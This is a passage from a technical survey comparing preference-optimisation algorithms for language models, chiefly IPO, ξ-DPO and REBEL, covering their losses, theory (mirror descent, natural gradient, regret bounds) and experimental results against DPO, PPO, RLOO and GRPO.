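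These results support the claim that β controls IPO more reliably than it controls DPO. They are weaker evidence of how well IPO learns, because in the largest tests the reference policy was already the right answer, which favours any method that stays near it. Azar and colleagues left tests on language models to future work.

### IPO on language models

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) ran that comparison in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β, and GPT-4 judged the summaries against those in the dataset. They compared DPO and IPO with SLiC, whose loss falls to zero once β·h reaches 1. For all three methods, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference. IPO ended closer to the reference at a given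 β and lost less quality, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no decline.

IPO and SLiC both stop increasing the gap h at a finite target, which is β·h = 1 for SLiC and for one form of IPO. SLiC still performed much like DPO, so the finite target alone does not explain IPO's advantage. Unlike SLiC, IPO also pulls a pair back after h passes the target.

Scale may also explain part of the difference. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) writes IPO's loss as (β·h − 0.5)², so the meaning of β varies between papers. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat DPO, IPO and SLiC as members of one family of convex losses. They find that different members reach similar trade-offs between performance and closeness to the reference policy, although the best settings differ. On that evidence, IPO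 makes β easier to use but does not clearly produce a better model when each method is well tuned.

### ξ-DPO: a constant chosen for each dataset

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, return to regression on a fixed gap. They start from SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference policy, scores each completion by its average log-probability per token, and asks for the winner's score to exceed the loser's by a margin. They turn this into a squared error and measure the gap as a ratio:

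m = (a_w − a_l) / |a_w + a_l|

where a_w and a_l are the average log-probabilities per token of the winning and losing completions. If these are −1 and −3, m is 0.5, and it is also 0.5 for −10 and −30. The ratio always lies between −1 and 1. The loss is the square of LeakyReLU(ξ − m), where ξ is the target. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero, so a pair beyond the target has almost no effect on training.

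The target is again a constant, but it differs between datasets. Fan and colleagues compute m for every pair before training and set ξ near the top of the distribution, at the 95th percentile when a strong reward model labelled the data and the 99.9th when a weaker one did. They call m a reward gap, but it comes from the policy's own probabilities, so neither ξ nor m measures how much better the winner is.

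They compared the methods on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers against its own. The table gives length-adjusted win rates in per cent.

| Model | Labelling model | ξ | Before training | DPO | IPO | SimPO | ξ-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Weaker | 0.90 | 24.0 | 40.2 | 35.9 | 43.8 | 47.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Weaker | 0.45 | 19.0 | 20.3 | 22.3 | 30.2 | 33.2 |
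| Llama 3 8B | Stronger | 0.35 | 24.0 | 51.9 | 40.6 | 55.6 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Stronger | 0.28 | 48.7 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 72.4 | 75.4 |

IPO scored below DPO in three of the four settings. ξ-DPO scored well above both, but most of its lead cannot come from the regression target. SimPO doesn't use that target, but it has the same length normalisation, also lacks a reference policy, and scored within 2 to 3.3 points of ξ-DPO.

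The constant ξ must be chosen carefully. On the Llama 3 data with stronger labels, moving ξ from the 95th to the 99.9th percentile cut the win rate from 57.5% to 19.2%, and the model began to repeat itself. Removing LeakyReLU restores IPO's pull back toward the target for pairs beyond it, and this cut the win rate to 21.7%, below the model's score before training. Only 5% of pairs start above the target in that setting, so training must push many others past it for the pull to have such a large effect. The same pull appeared to help IPO in the summarisation experiments, where the gap was measured relative to a reference policy.

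Fan and colleagues suggest that future work could use a separate ξ for each training example. A target that reflected the quality of the two completions would need information beyond the label, such as the ratings that RIPO, a variant of IPO, uses.

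## REBEL: regression to the difference in rewards

REBEL ("regression to relative reward based RL") sets the target for each pair of completions to the difference between their rewards. Gao and colleagues designed it as a simpler replacement for PPO, so it uses completions that the policy generates throughout training and a reward function scores, rather than starting from a dataset of winners and losers. The reward function is usually a reward model, but it can be any program that returns a number for a prompt and a completion.

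### One round of training

Each round starts from the current policy, π_t, and has five steps:

1. For each prompt x in a batch, draw one completion y from π_t and a second completion y′ from a base distribution µ. µ can be a fixed dataset, but in the language experiments the current policy writes both.
2. Score both completions and subtract to get the reward gap, g = r(x,y) − r(x,y′).
3. Record the log-probability of each completion under π_t.
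4. Use gradient descent to find a policy π that makes the average of (h/η − g)² as small as possible.
5. Make the result the new current policy, π_{t+1}, and start again with new completions.

The log-ratio gap in step 4 is

h(y,y′) = log[π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)] − log[π(y′|x)/π_t(y′|x)]

DPO and IPO measure h against the original reference policy throughout training. REBEL measures it against π_t, which changes every round, so h returns to zero at the start of each round.

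The number η equals 1/β and determines how far the policy should move in one round, whereas the optimiser's learning rate determines how quickly gradient descent gets there. In the summarisation experiments, η was 1, each batch had 512 prompts, and the optimiser made four passes over each batch before the next round.

The policy that maximises expected reward minus (1/η)·KL(π ‖ π_t) has h = η·g for every pair, by the identity behind DPO with π_t as the reference policy. The lecture slides *Regressing Relative Reward* note that this policy has zero loss whatever distribution the pairs come from. The choice of µ therefore matters only because the fit is imperfect in practice.

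Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, describes the loss in another way. For each completion, let

d(y) = r(x,y) − log[π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)]/η

The loss for a pair is then [d(y) − d(y′)]². If both completions are independent draws from π_t, the average loss is twice the variance of d. Minimising it therefore makes d as nearly constant as possible across a prompt's completions. At the optimum, the constant is log Z(x)/η.

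### How the reward gap enters the gradient

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

(2/η)·(h/η − g) · [∇log π(y|x) − ∇log π(y′|x)]

At the start of a round, h is zero, so the first step pushes the two completions apart with strength 2g/η, in proportion to the reward gap. In DPO and IPO, the first step has the same strength for every pair, β/2 for DPO and 1/β for IPO.

The table shows the push on h for completions A, B and C, with rewards 2.0, 1.9 and −1.0 and β = η = 1. A negative number means the step brings the two completions closer together. The learning rate can rescale a whole row, so the useful comparison is within each row.

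| Loss | A over B, h = 0 | A over C, h = 0 | A over B, h = 0.1 | A over C, h = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one label | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.047 |
| IPO, one label | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | −5 |
| REBEL | 0.2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

REBEL initially pushes A and C apart thirty times as hard as A and B, and it stops pushing each pair apart when h reaches the correct value for that pair.

Wen Sun, one of REBEL's designers, shows in lecture notes that REBEL's first gradient step matches that of REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), an older method that subtracts the reward of the other sampled completions from each completion's own reward (Sun and Aggarwal, 2025, *RL via Regressing Relative Rewards*). REBEL adds the term h/η, which weakens the update as the policy approaches the target and reverses it beyond the target. This term has an effect only if training takes several gradient steps on the same completions.

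*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) proposes taking only one step on the squared loss, partly because the full loss requires both completions to be in the same micro-batch, the part of a batch that the hardware processes at once. This requirement conflicts with how large training systems divide up their work.

### Drift from the starting model

Suppose training starts from a policy that gives A, B and C probability one third each, uses η = 1, and fits the rewards exactly in every round. The first round gives the RLHF optimum at β = 1, with probabilities 0.51, 0.46 and 0.03. The second round again multiplies each probability by the exponential of its reward and rescales. The net score in the table still includes the KL penalty measured from the starting policy.

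| Rounds | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from start | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 1.88 | 0.31 | 1.57 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.001 | 1.95 | 0.40 | 1.55 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.27 | almost 0 | 1.97 | 0.52 | 1.46 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.05 | almost 0 | 2.00 | 0.91 | 1.09 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

After t exact rounds, REBEL's policy is the one RLHF would reach in a single optimisation with β = 1/(t·η). Each round's KL penalty only limits the distance from the previous policy, so the total distance from the starting model keeps growing. In the limit, the policy always answers A, as it does when DPO trains on one label per pair.

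REBEL takes a different path to that limit. It almost eliminates C within two rounds but takes about thirty to reduce B to 5%, because each round adds only 0.1 to the log-ratio gap between A and B. A developer who stops early therefore keeps A and B nearly tied. But many rounds can turn a small error in the reward function into a large difference in behaviour. If a reward model wrongly scored B at 2.1, B would have 95% of the probability after thirty rounds. Sun and Aggarwal consider drift acceptable if the developer trusts the reward model.

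In some experiments, Gao and colleagues limited the drift by putting a second KL term inside the reward:

r(x,y) = reward model score − γ·log[π_t(y|x)/π_0(y|x)]

Here π_0 is the starting model, and a completion's reward falls as π_t raises its probability above the original level. If each round is solved exactly, the policy now converges to π_0(y|x)·exp(score/γ), rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. This is the RLHF optimum with β = γ, and η affects only how quickly the policy gets there. The summarisation experiments and one of the two chat experiments used γ = 0.05, which would give A a final probability of 0.88 and B 0.12.

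The other chat experiment, on Llama 3 8B, set γ to zero and ran three rounds over a whole dataset, with η at one million, then 10,000, then 100. In the first round, a reward gap of 0.1 gives a target of h = 100,000, far beyond what training can reach. h/η therefore stays negligible, and the push on each pair remains proportional to its reward gap for the whole round. The KL penalty was too weak to keep the policy near the starting model, but a small learning rate and a single pass over the data per round did so. The sizes of the gaps could affect this model through the strength of each push, but hardly through the finite targets that distinguish regression from a policy gradient.

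Measured drift from the starting model does not follow the theory closely either. In a summarisation test with a 2.8-billion-parameter model and γ = 0.05, the final KL divergence from that model was 10.4 at η = 0.3, 14.2 at η = 0.7 and 29.0 at η = 1, but only 16.9 at η = 2. We would expect the increase up to η = 1 if the runs ended before the two KL terms balanced. The divergence would not fall at η = 2 if each round's regression were solved exactly, so the fits in that run were probably far from exact.

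### Mirror descent

Mirror descent is a general optimisation method that, at each step, maximises a linear approximation of the objective minus a penalty for moving away from the current point. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities π(y|x), so with a KL penalty the step is exactly the multiplication by exp(η·r(x,y)) in the example. Gao and colleagues use this to apply known guarantees for mirror descent to REBEL. If every round fits exactly, expected reward never falls, the policy moves a limited distance per round when rewards are bounded, and after T rounds the gap in expected reward from the best policy is of order 1/T.

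These guarantees are also why they move the anchor. They argue that if each round instead penalised distance from π_0, steady improvement would be difficult to prove, because an imperfectly trained policy could move back and forth within a fixed distance of π_0.

An exact fit is possible only if the policy class contains the target. Zhang shows that when it does not, the regression can have a different optimum from the RLHF objective it was derived from. The regression minimises the squared log-ratio between the policy and the target, averaged over completions from the sampling policy. RLHF minimises the KL divergence from the policy to the target, which weights completions by how often the trained policy produces them.

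The three-action example that Shi and colleagues used against DPO shows how much this can matter. In that example, the policy can avoid the bad action only by favouring one of the two good ones. With a reward of 3 for the good actions and η = 10, the regression targets for the three pairs are 0, 30 and 30. As under DPO, the two comparisons with the bad action pull u, the log-ratio gap between the good actions, with equal force in opposite directions. One round of REBEL from the uniform policy therefore leaves the policy unchanged, even though REBEL uses the exact reward gaps and a better policy is available.

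Repeated rounds can escape this balance. Suppose sampling noise gives the first action a slightly higher probability than the second. The next round then samples the first action more often, so the two pulls no longer cancel, and an exact fit makes its small lead in u about eleven times as large. A single regression on a fixed set of pairs cannot do this, because the effect depends on moving the anchor and drawing new samples each round.

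### The natural policy gradient

The natural policy gradient, which Sham Kakade introduced in 2001, approximates mirror descent for parameterized policies. An ordinary gradient step limits how much the parameters change, but a small change in one parameter can alter the policy far more than a large change in another. The natural gradient corrects for this by multiplying the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how quickly the KL divergence grows as the parameters change.

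REBEL leads to the same update through the Gauss–Newton method for least-squares problems. Let δ be the change in the parameters. Near π_t, h is approximately

[∇log π_t(y|x) − ∇log π_t(y′|x)] · δ

Substituting this into the loss leaves an ordinary linear regression for δ. Gao and colleagues prove that the smallest solution is the natural gradient update. This update weights each completion's gradient by its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of π_t.

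The natural gradient is impractical for large models because the Fisher matrix has one row and one column for every parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the matrix has 64 billion billion entries. REBEL avoids the matrix by running ordinary gradient descent on the original squared loss. It can take many steps towards the regression solution, each requiring much less computation than the single step the natural gradient method would take.

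The second completion also serves as a baseline, a number that policy-gradient methods subtract from the reward to reduce noise. Subtracting any number that does not depend on y leaves the average gradient unchanged. Suppose the rewards of A, B and C were 102, 101.9 and 99. Without a baseline, REINFORCE would strongly raise the probability of whichever completion it sampled, including C, and the difference between C and the others would emerge only after averaging over many samples. In a pair with A, C's reward minus the baseline is −3, so its probability falls immediately. REBEL does not need a critic, the second network that PPO usually trains alongside the policy to provide a baseline.

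The reward of a single completion is a noisy baseline. If rewards already average close to zero, subtracting the reward of another random completion can add more noise than it removes. RLOO with four completions per prompt uses the average reward of the other three as the baseline for each completion, but it generates twice as much text as sampling two.

### The regret bound

The guarantees for mirror descent assume a perfect fit on every possible completion, which no training run achieves. Theorem 1 in the REBEL paper requires only a good average fit on the kind of pairs that training uses. After T rounds with a suitable η, at least one of the learned policies, π̂, satisfies the following for every comparison policy π*:

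expected reward of π* − expected reward of π̂ ≤ O( √(1/T) + √(C·ε) )

The number ε is an upper limit on the regression's mean squared error in every round, over pairs with y drawn from π_t and y′ from µ. C is the largest value of π*(y|x)/µ(y|x) over all prompts and completions, and it measures how well µ covers the comparison policy π*. If π* always produces a completion that µ produces half the time, this ratio is 2. If µ never produces a completion that π* can produce, C is infinite.

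With its constants, the bound proved in Appendix D is 2A·√(ln|Y|/T) + √(10·C·ε), where |Y| is the number of possible completions and A limits the size of the learned advantages. For completions of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, ln|Y| is about 1,082, so bringing the first term below A/10 would take more than 400,000 rounds. This figure is pessimistic because the theorem assumes training starts from a uniform distribution over all strings. One line of the proof allows any starting policy if ln|Y| is replaced by the KL divergence from π* to that policy. If the starting model already gives the ideal answer once in a thousand attempts, that divergence is 6.9 and about 2,800 rounds are enough.

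The second term does not shrink with more rounds. Suppose ε is 0.001 and π* always gives the best answer. If µ produces that answer half the time, the term is about 0.14. If µ produces it once in 10,000 attempts, the term is 10, which is more than three times the whole range of rewards in the example, so the bound is too loose to be informative. The term is larger in the second case because the average error can be small even when the error on a rare completion is very large. REBEL might still find the answer, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

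Gao and colleagues argue that ε should be small because transformers are flexible. They plot the regression error during training of a 6.9-billion-parameter model and describe it as relatively low for rewards mostly between −10 and 10. This is weak evidence of a good fit, because the error can also fall when the policy starts to produce similar completions. In the three-completion example, a policy left unchanged for a whole round would have a mean squared error of 3.87 in the first round, 0.44 after one exact round and 0.03 after two. After two exact rounds, the policy rarely samples C, so nearly all the reward differences are small.

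The choice of µ partly controls C. In the Llama 3 experiment, the policy generated five completions for each prompt, and the pair consisted of the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest. Including the best of five makes µ cover better policies, and including the worst widens the reward gap.

When π_t supplies the pairs, C can also change during training. If the policy produces good completions less often, later rounds contain fewer of them to learn from. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, study this problem using the average number of attempts a policy takes to produce an optimal completion. They construct a case in which the starting model takes at most six, but REINFORCE makes the optimal completion exponentially rare before recovering, even while expected reward rises. A KL penalty towards the starting model does not prevent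 this, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal final policy is also too weak to keep the optimal completion from becoming rare during training.

The same effect appears with A, B and C. Suppose the policy starts at 5% for A, 90% for B and 5% for C, with a separate score for each. REINFORCE changes each score in proportion to the product of the completion's current probability and its advantage. This product is 0.012 for A and 0.126 for B, so B's score rises about ten times as much as A's, and the probability of A falls even though A is the best completion. An exact round of mirror descent at η = 1 raises A from 5% to 5.8%. Such a round can never lower the probability of the best completion, because no other completion has a larger multiplier.

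Resetting the reference policy after each round allows a strong penalty within a round without limiting how far the policy can move over all rounds. Huang and colleagues prove that a version of REBEL in which both completions come from the current policy can learn a near-optimal policy. The number of samples and gradient steps it needs depends on how often the starting model produces optimal completions. Their proof covers policies that learn a single layer on top of fixed features, so it does not extend to fine-tuning a whole language model, which also changes the features.

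### Preferences that form a cycle

For cyclic preferences, which no reward function can represent, Appendix C of the REBEL paper replaces the reward with a preference model:

l(x,y,y′) = 2·P(y beats y′ | x) − 1

This is 1 if annotators always prefer y, −1 if they always prefer y′, and 0 if they are evenly split. The aim is to find a minimax winner, a policy whose completions win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other policy. Such a policy always exists if it can choose between completions at random. It is an equilibrium strategy of a game in which two players each choose a policy and the preferred completion wins.

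The algorithm uses self-play, following an earlier method by Swamy and colleagues. In addition to y and y′, it draws a third completion, y″, from π_t as a common opponent, and fits h/η to

l(x,y,y″) − l(x,y′,y″)

Averaged over opponents, this is the difference between how well y and y′ do against the current policy. If only single labels are available, the algorithm can subtract one win-or-loss result from the other. Scoring wins as 1 and losses as 0 halves the average target, which has the same effect as halving η.

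Suppose the cycle is perfect, so that A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, and the policy gives them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. Against this policy, A scores 0, B scores −0.25 and C scores 0.25. C gains probability because it beats A, which is common. Once C is common, B will gain because it beats C. The minimax winner gives each completion a probability of one third.

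IPO also uses average win rates, but its opponents come from a fixed distribution. This can change the result even when the preferences contain no cycle. In the earlier case where annotators prefer A to C only 88% of the time, IPO gave B slightly more probability than A. Under self-play, B also gains at first, because it does better against C. But C soon becomes rare, so B mostly faces A and usually loses, and the minimax winner is the policy that always answers A.

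Theorem 2 gives a bound of the same form as Theorem 1, for a mixture that picks one of the T learned policies at random. The bound does not apply to the last policy alone, which may still be moving around the cycle. Its coverage condition is also much stronger, because µ must cover every possible policy, not just one good one. C then depends on the completion µ is least likely to produce, and there are so many possible completions that no practical distribution keeps C small. Gao and colleagues conjecture that general preferences make this condition unavoidable. Their experiments all use reward functions, and they leave tests with a preference model to future work.

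## How REBEL compared with DPO and other methods in experiments

The REBEL paper comes closest to testing whether the size of the reward gap helps when it compares REBEL with Iterative DPO, a control that Gao and colleagues made by putting the DPO loss into REBEL's training loop. Iterative DPO generates and scores completions the same way as REBEL, but its loss uses only which of the two completions scored higher. A pair whose rewards differ by 0.1 therefore produces the same training signal as a pair whose rewards differ by 3.0.

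### Summarising Reddit posts

The main experiments used the TL;DR dataset, in which a model summarises Reddit posts. Gao and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes, each with a reward model of the same size. GPT-4 compared 600 of each model's summaries with human-written ones. Ordinary DPO learned from a fixed set of human preferences, while the other methods generated their own summaries during training. The table gives win rates in per cent and the KL divergence from the starting model.

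| Method | Win rate, 1.4B | KL, 1.4B | Win rate, 2.8B | KL, 2.8B | Win rate, 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 24.9 | – | 28.2 | – | 45.2 |
| DPO | 42.7 | 29.6 | 53.7 | 64.3 | 68.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2 | 29.7 | 63.1 | 28.1 | – |
| PPO | 51.7 | 29.3 | 67.4 | 27.2 | 77.6 |
| RLOO, four samples | – | – | – | – | 77.9 |
| REBEL | 55.1 | 32.6 | 70.2 | 29.0 | 78.1 |

REBEL beat Iterative DPO by 7.9 points at 1.4 billion parameters and by 7.1 points at 2.8 billion. These results are averages over three random seeds, with standard deviations of about 1.3 points, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the lead. Using fresh completions also helped. Iterative DPO, which uses them but still ignores the size of the reward difference, beat ordinary DPO by 4.5 points on the smaller model and 9.4 on the larger one.

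It is harder to say how much of REBEL's lead comes from using the reward gaps. Its summaries scored only slightly higher on the reward model used to train both methods, by 0.11 at the smaller size and 0.07 at the larger. If those scores are in Bradley–Terry units, raising every summary's score by 0.11 can add at most 2.8 points to a win rate, and raising it by 0.07 can add at most 1.8. In that case, most of the lead must come from qualities that affected GPT-4's judgments but not the reward model's scores. PPO shows the same pattern. At 2.8 billion parameters, it had the same average reward as Iterative DPO, 2.37, and a similar KL divergence, but its win rate was 4.3 points higher.

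The two methods also differed in how strongly they held the policy near its previous version. REBEL used η = 1, which corresponds to β = 1, while Iterative DPO used β = 0.05. With β = 0.05, DPO's weight on a pair falls only from 0.025 to 0.023 as h rises from 0 to 3.0. Within a round, Iterative DPO therefore keeps pushing completions apart well after REBEL's regression would stop.

REBEL's win rate depended heavily on η. With the 2.8-billion-parameter model, it was 55.5% at η = 0.3, 59.9% at 0.7, 70.2% at 1 and 62.5% at 2. Only η = 1 beat Iterative DPO's 63.1%. The other three runs stayed much closer to the starting model, which may partly explain their lower win rates. Gao and colleagues list a single β for Iterative DPO, and a similar search over β might have improved its win rate.

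Iterative DPO also loses more information about the size of the reward difference than DPO trained on many human labels. People often disagree about close pairs, and the split in their labels reflects how small the gap is. But if a reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 1.9, A is labeled the winner every time. Drawing each label at random, with A winning 52.5% of the time, would have kept this information without changing DPO's loss.

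On the largest summarisation model, with 6.9 billion parameters, REBEL, PPO and RLOO scored within half a point of one another, less than the 1.7-point standard deviation of REBEL's own result. Gao and colleagues took the PPO and RLOO figures from two other papers and did not run Iterative DPO at this size. These results therefore provide no evidence about whether using reward gaps helps when the rest of the training loop is the same, but they do suggest that REBEL can match PPO with a simpler algorithm. On the 2.8-billion-parameter model, REBEL was faster and used less memory than PPO or RLOO with four samples, and it needed about as much time and memory as Iterative DPO.

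### DPO and REBEL on the same completions

In the experiment on Llama 3 8B Instruct, a reward model called ArmoRM scored five completions to each of the roughly 64,000 prompts in UltraFeedback. DPO and the first iteration of REBEL both trained on the best and worst completion for each prompt. DPO used only which of the two scored higher, while REBEL also used the difference between their scores. Later REBEL iterations generated new completions, so only the first is directly comparable with DPO.

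| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.9 | 22.6 | 22.3 | 8.10 |
| DPO | 44.9 | 41.6 | 34.0 | 8.11 |
| REBEL, iteration 1 | 48.3 | 41.8 | 34.5 | 8.13 |
| REBEL, iteration 2 | 50.0 | 48.5 | 30.4 | 8.07 |
| REBEL, iteration 3 | 49.7 | 48.1 | 30.0 | 8.01 |

Arena Hard is a set of difficult user requests, and MT-Bench is a set of 80 open-ended questions that GPT-4 grades out of 10. Gao and colleagues conclude that the first iteration shows the benefit of fine-grained reward gaps. In that iteration, REBEL scored higher than DPO on eight of the ten reported measures, but most of the differences were half a point or less. The clear exception is the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where REBEL led by 3.4 points. The raw win rates were almost equal, so REBEL probably led on this measure because it won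 about as often with shorter answers.

DPO may also have had room to improve. Fan and colleagues later reported a length-adjusted win rate of 51.9% for DPO in their ξ-DPO experiments, which also started from a Llama 3 8B model and used labels from a strong reward model. That is higher than any of the three REBEL iterations and 7 points higher than DPO scored in the REBEL experiments. The two setups were not identical, but the gap between the DPO results makes REBEL's 3.4-point lead over DPO less convincing.

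Gao and colleagues paired the best and worst of five completions, which probably reduced the advantage of knowing the gaps. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the gap between the best and worst of five is on average about twice the gap between two random completions, and it varies about half as much relative to its average. Near-ties like A and B become rare, so treating every pair alike causes less error.

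The second and third iterations improved both AlpacaEval 2 scores but lowered the Arena Hard score from 34.5 to 30.0. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted the training prompts because each iteration reused the whole dataset. The best model was the second iteration by AlpacaEval 2 but the first by Arena Hard.

### What changes along with the label

Replacing DPO's loss with REBEL's makes the loss depend on the size of the reward difference, but it also replaces a logistic loss with a squared one. In the summarisation runs, the squared loss alone could have helped by giving each pair a finite target to stop at. The best control would be an online version of IPO, which uses a squared loss but ignores the size of the reward difference. If REBEL beat it at a similar KL divergence, the use of reward differences would be the most likely reason. None of the experiments in this section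 includes that control.

The shape of the loss matters less in the Llama 3 test. In the first iteration, η was so high that REBEL's finite targets had almost no effect, so REBEL differed from DPO mainly in giving more weight to pairs with larger reward gaps. The advantage of using the gap size was small in this cleaner test.

### Other comparisons in the REBEL paper

Gao and colleagues also compared REBEL with advantage-induced policy alignment (APA), another method that fits log-probabilities to rewards with a squared loss. They trained OpenChat-3.5 with the reward model and prompts that APA's designers had used for their public model, Starling-LM-7B-alpha. REBEL scored 8.06 on MT-Bench, against 7.43 for APA. On AlpacaEval 2, REBEL had a higher length-adjusted win rate (17.3% against 14.7%) but a lower raw win rate (12.8% against 14.2%). Both methods use the sizes of rewards, so the result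 is only weak evidence about losses that use only the order of preferences.

In another test, REBEL and a clipped policy-gradient method based on PPO were each used to train an image generator to make pictures of animals that score highly with a model that predicts human aesthetic ratings. REBEL improved faster at first, but the two methods ended at similar scores.

### Multi-turn conversations

*Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) extends REBEL to conversations and compares DPO, REBEL and RLOO under the same four ways of collecting data. Researchers from the REBEL group trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on conversations of up to five turns, with a larger Llama model simulating the user and ArmoRM scoring each conversation. DPO used the scores only to determine which reply won. GPT-4 compared the trained models' replies with the original model's, and the table shows the win rate averaged over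 five turns.

| How the training pairs were collected | DPO | REBEL | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing replies at the last turn | 45.8 | 46.7 | 46.4 |
| New replies at the last turn of existing conversations | 51.6 | 51.5 | 44.3 |
| New replies at the last turn of new conversations | 53.7 | 54.2 | 48.0 |
| New replies at any turn of existing conversations | 52.7 | 54.2 | 50.2 |

REBEL's scores ranged from 0.1 points below DPO's to 1.5 points above. With 500 test conversations, each average has a standard error of at least one point, so none of these differences is clear. Changing the data had a much larger effect. Moving from existing replies to wholly new conversations added about 8 points for either method.

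RLOO also weights its updates by reward differences, yet it did worse than DPO in three of the four settings. This may be because training made many updates on each large batch of conversations. REBEL's h/η term weakens an update once the policy has learned it, and DPO's weights shrink to similar effect, but RLOO has no such mechanism. If this explanation is right, controlling the later updates on a batch helped more than using the size of the reward differences.

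### A larger offline comparison

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, used DPO and REBEL as baselines for a new method, so they had no obvious reason to favour one over the other. They trained 225 models with each algorithm, varying the learning rate, β and the source of the completions, and used a validation set to choose the best model for each setting. They used ArmoRM to compute the rewards for REBEL and to rank each pair for DPO. They tested only REBEL's first iteration, with a fixed reference policy, so the results apply to its regression loss but not to its repeated rounds.

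| Starting model | Prompts | DPO, length-adjusted | REBEL, length-adjusted | DPO, raw | REBEL, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Magpie-Air | 47.7 | 46.3 | 53.7 | 45.5 |
| Llama 8B | UltraFeedback | 39.4 | 39.5 | 34.3 | 37.8 |
| Mistral 7B | Magpie-Air | 42.1 | 40.7 | 49.8 | 46.5 |
| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 31.5 | 39.0 | 35.5 |

On AlpacaEval 2's length-adjusted win rate, REBEL matched DPO in one setting and trailed it in the other three, even though it had all the information DPO had plus the size of the reward differences. The largest difference in win rate was 7.3 points, for Mistral on UltraFeedback, yet the two models had almost identical length-adjusted rewards on held-out prompts (0.1465 for DPO and 0.1466 for REBEL). As with the summaries, the methods differed much more in GPT-4's preferences than in the rewards they had optimised. The source of completions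 was chosen separately for each algorithm, so the best DPO and REBEL models may also have been trained on different text.

Using the size of the reward differences may have helped REBEL avoid a bias towards long answers. In the best Llama model trained on Magpie-Air with DPO, longer answers tended to have higher implicit rewards. The corresponding REBEL model showed no such trend. Matrenok and colleagues suggest that ArmoRM's designers had trained its scores to counteract a bias towards long answers, and that DPO lost some of this correction by using only which answer scored higher. The AlpacaEval 2 results for these two models fit this explanation, since adjusting for length cut DPO's lead from 8.2 points to 1.4. The same effect could explain REBEL's lead on the length-adjusted measure in the Llama 3 experiment, which also used ArmoRM.

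Matrenok and colleagues also trained the Llama model on programming problems from LeetCode, using the share of test cases passed as the reward. The average pass rate rose from 20.9% to 30.2% with DPO but only to 26.1% with REBEL. They argue that the baselines did worse than their method because converting rewards to preferences discards information. That cannot explain why REBEL did worse than DPO, because REBEL keeps the size of each reward difference.

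### Online training with video and mathematics

REBEL did better in *DeepVideo-R1* (2025), which compares eight training methods, some established and some new, on questions about videos. All started from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that takes video and text as input. The baselines included group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several completions per prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of their rewards. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the benchmark's three levels.

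| Method | Familiar tasks and settings | New settings | New tasks and settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reg-GRPO | 44.2 | 44.2 | 39.5 |
| REBEL | 41.8 | 43.7 | 38.0 |
| GRPO | 39.6 | 41.0 | 35.4 |
| Online DPO | 37.1 | 38.1 | 31.9 |
| DPO | 35.8 | 35.2 | 30.8 |
| RLOO | 35.0 | 37.4 | 31.3 |
| Before training | 31.3 | 32.7 | 27.0 |

REBEL beat Online DPO by between 4.7 and 6.1 points, the strongest later result in its favour, although the comparison has no error bars. But RLOO, which also uses reward differences, again finished below Online DPO. The paper's proposed method, Reg-GRPO, combines regression with GRPO's scaled rewards and finished first. GRPO scales rewards by dividing by their standard deviation, which preserves the relative spacing of a prompt's completions but removes the overall size of their gaps, so the best method in this test was trained without information on whether a prompt's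 completions were close in quality or far apart.

*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which several of REBEL's designers also worked on, compared REBEL with PPO and GRPO on mathematics using Qwen2.5 models. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the rewards in each pair were either tied or differed by 1, and REBEL's only information beyond the order was which pairs were tied. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 74.6% of the MATH500 problems correctly when trained with REBEL, 74.4% with PPO and 73.2% with GRPO. Training took 14.7 hours with REBEL and about 20 hours with each of the others.

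REBEL needs more memory than GRPO because it has to process both completions in a pair together. At this size it used 98.8% of the available GPU memory, compared with 77.8% for GRPO. When Brantley and colleagues moved to a smaller model with a context of 16,384 tokens, REBEL ran out of memory and they had to leave it out of the comparison.

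## Matching a reward model on a fixed dataset

REBEL's regression also works without generating text during training. Fisch and colleagues start from a fixed set of prompts with two completions each, score every completion once with a reward model, and train the policy to match the differences between the scores. They call this reward model distillation, after the older practice of training one network to reproduce another's outputs. For one pair, the loss is

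loss = (r(x,y) − r(x,y′) − β·h(y,y′))²

Here h compares the policy with the original reference policy, as in DPO, so the anchor never moves.

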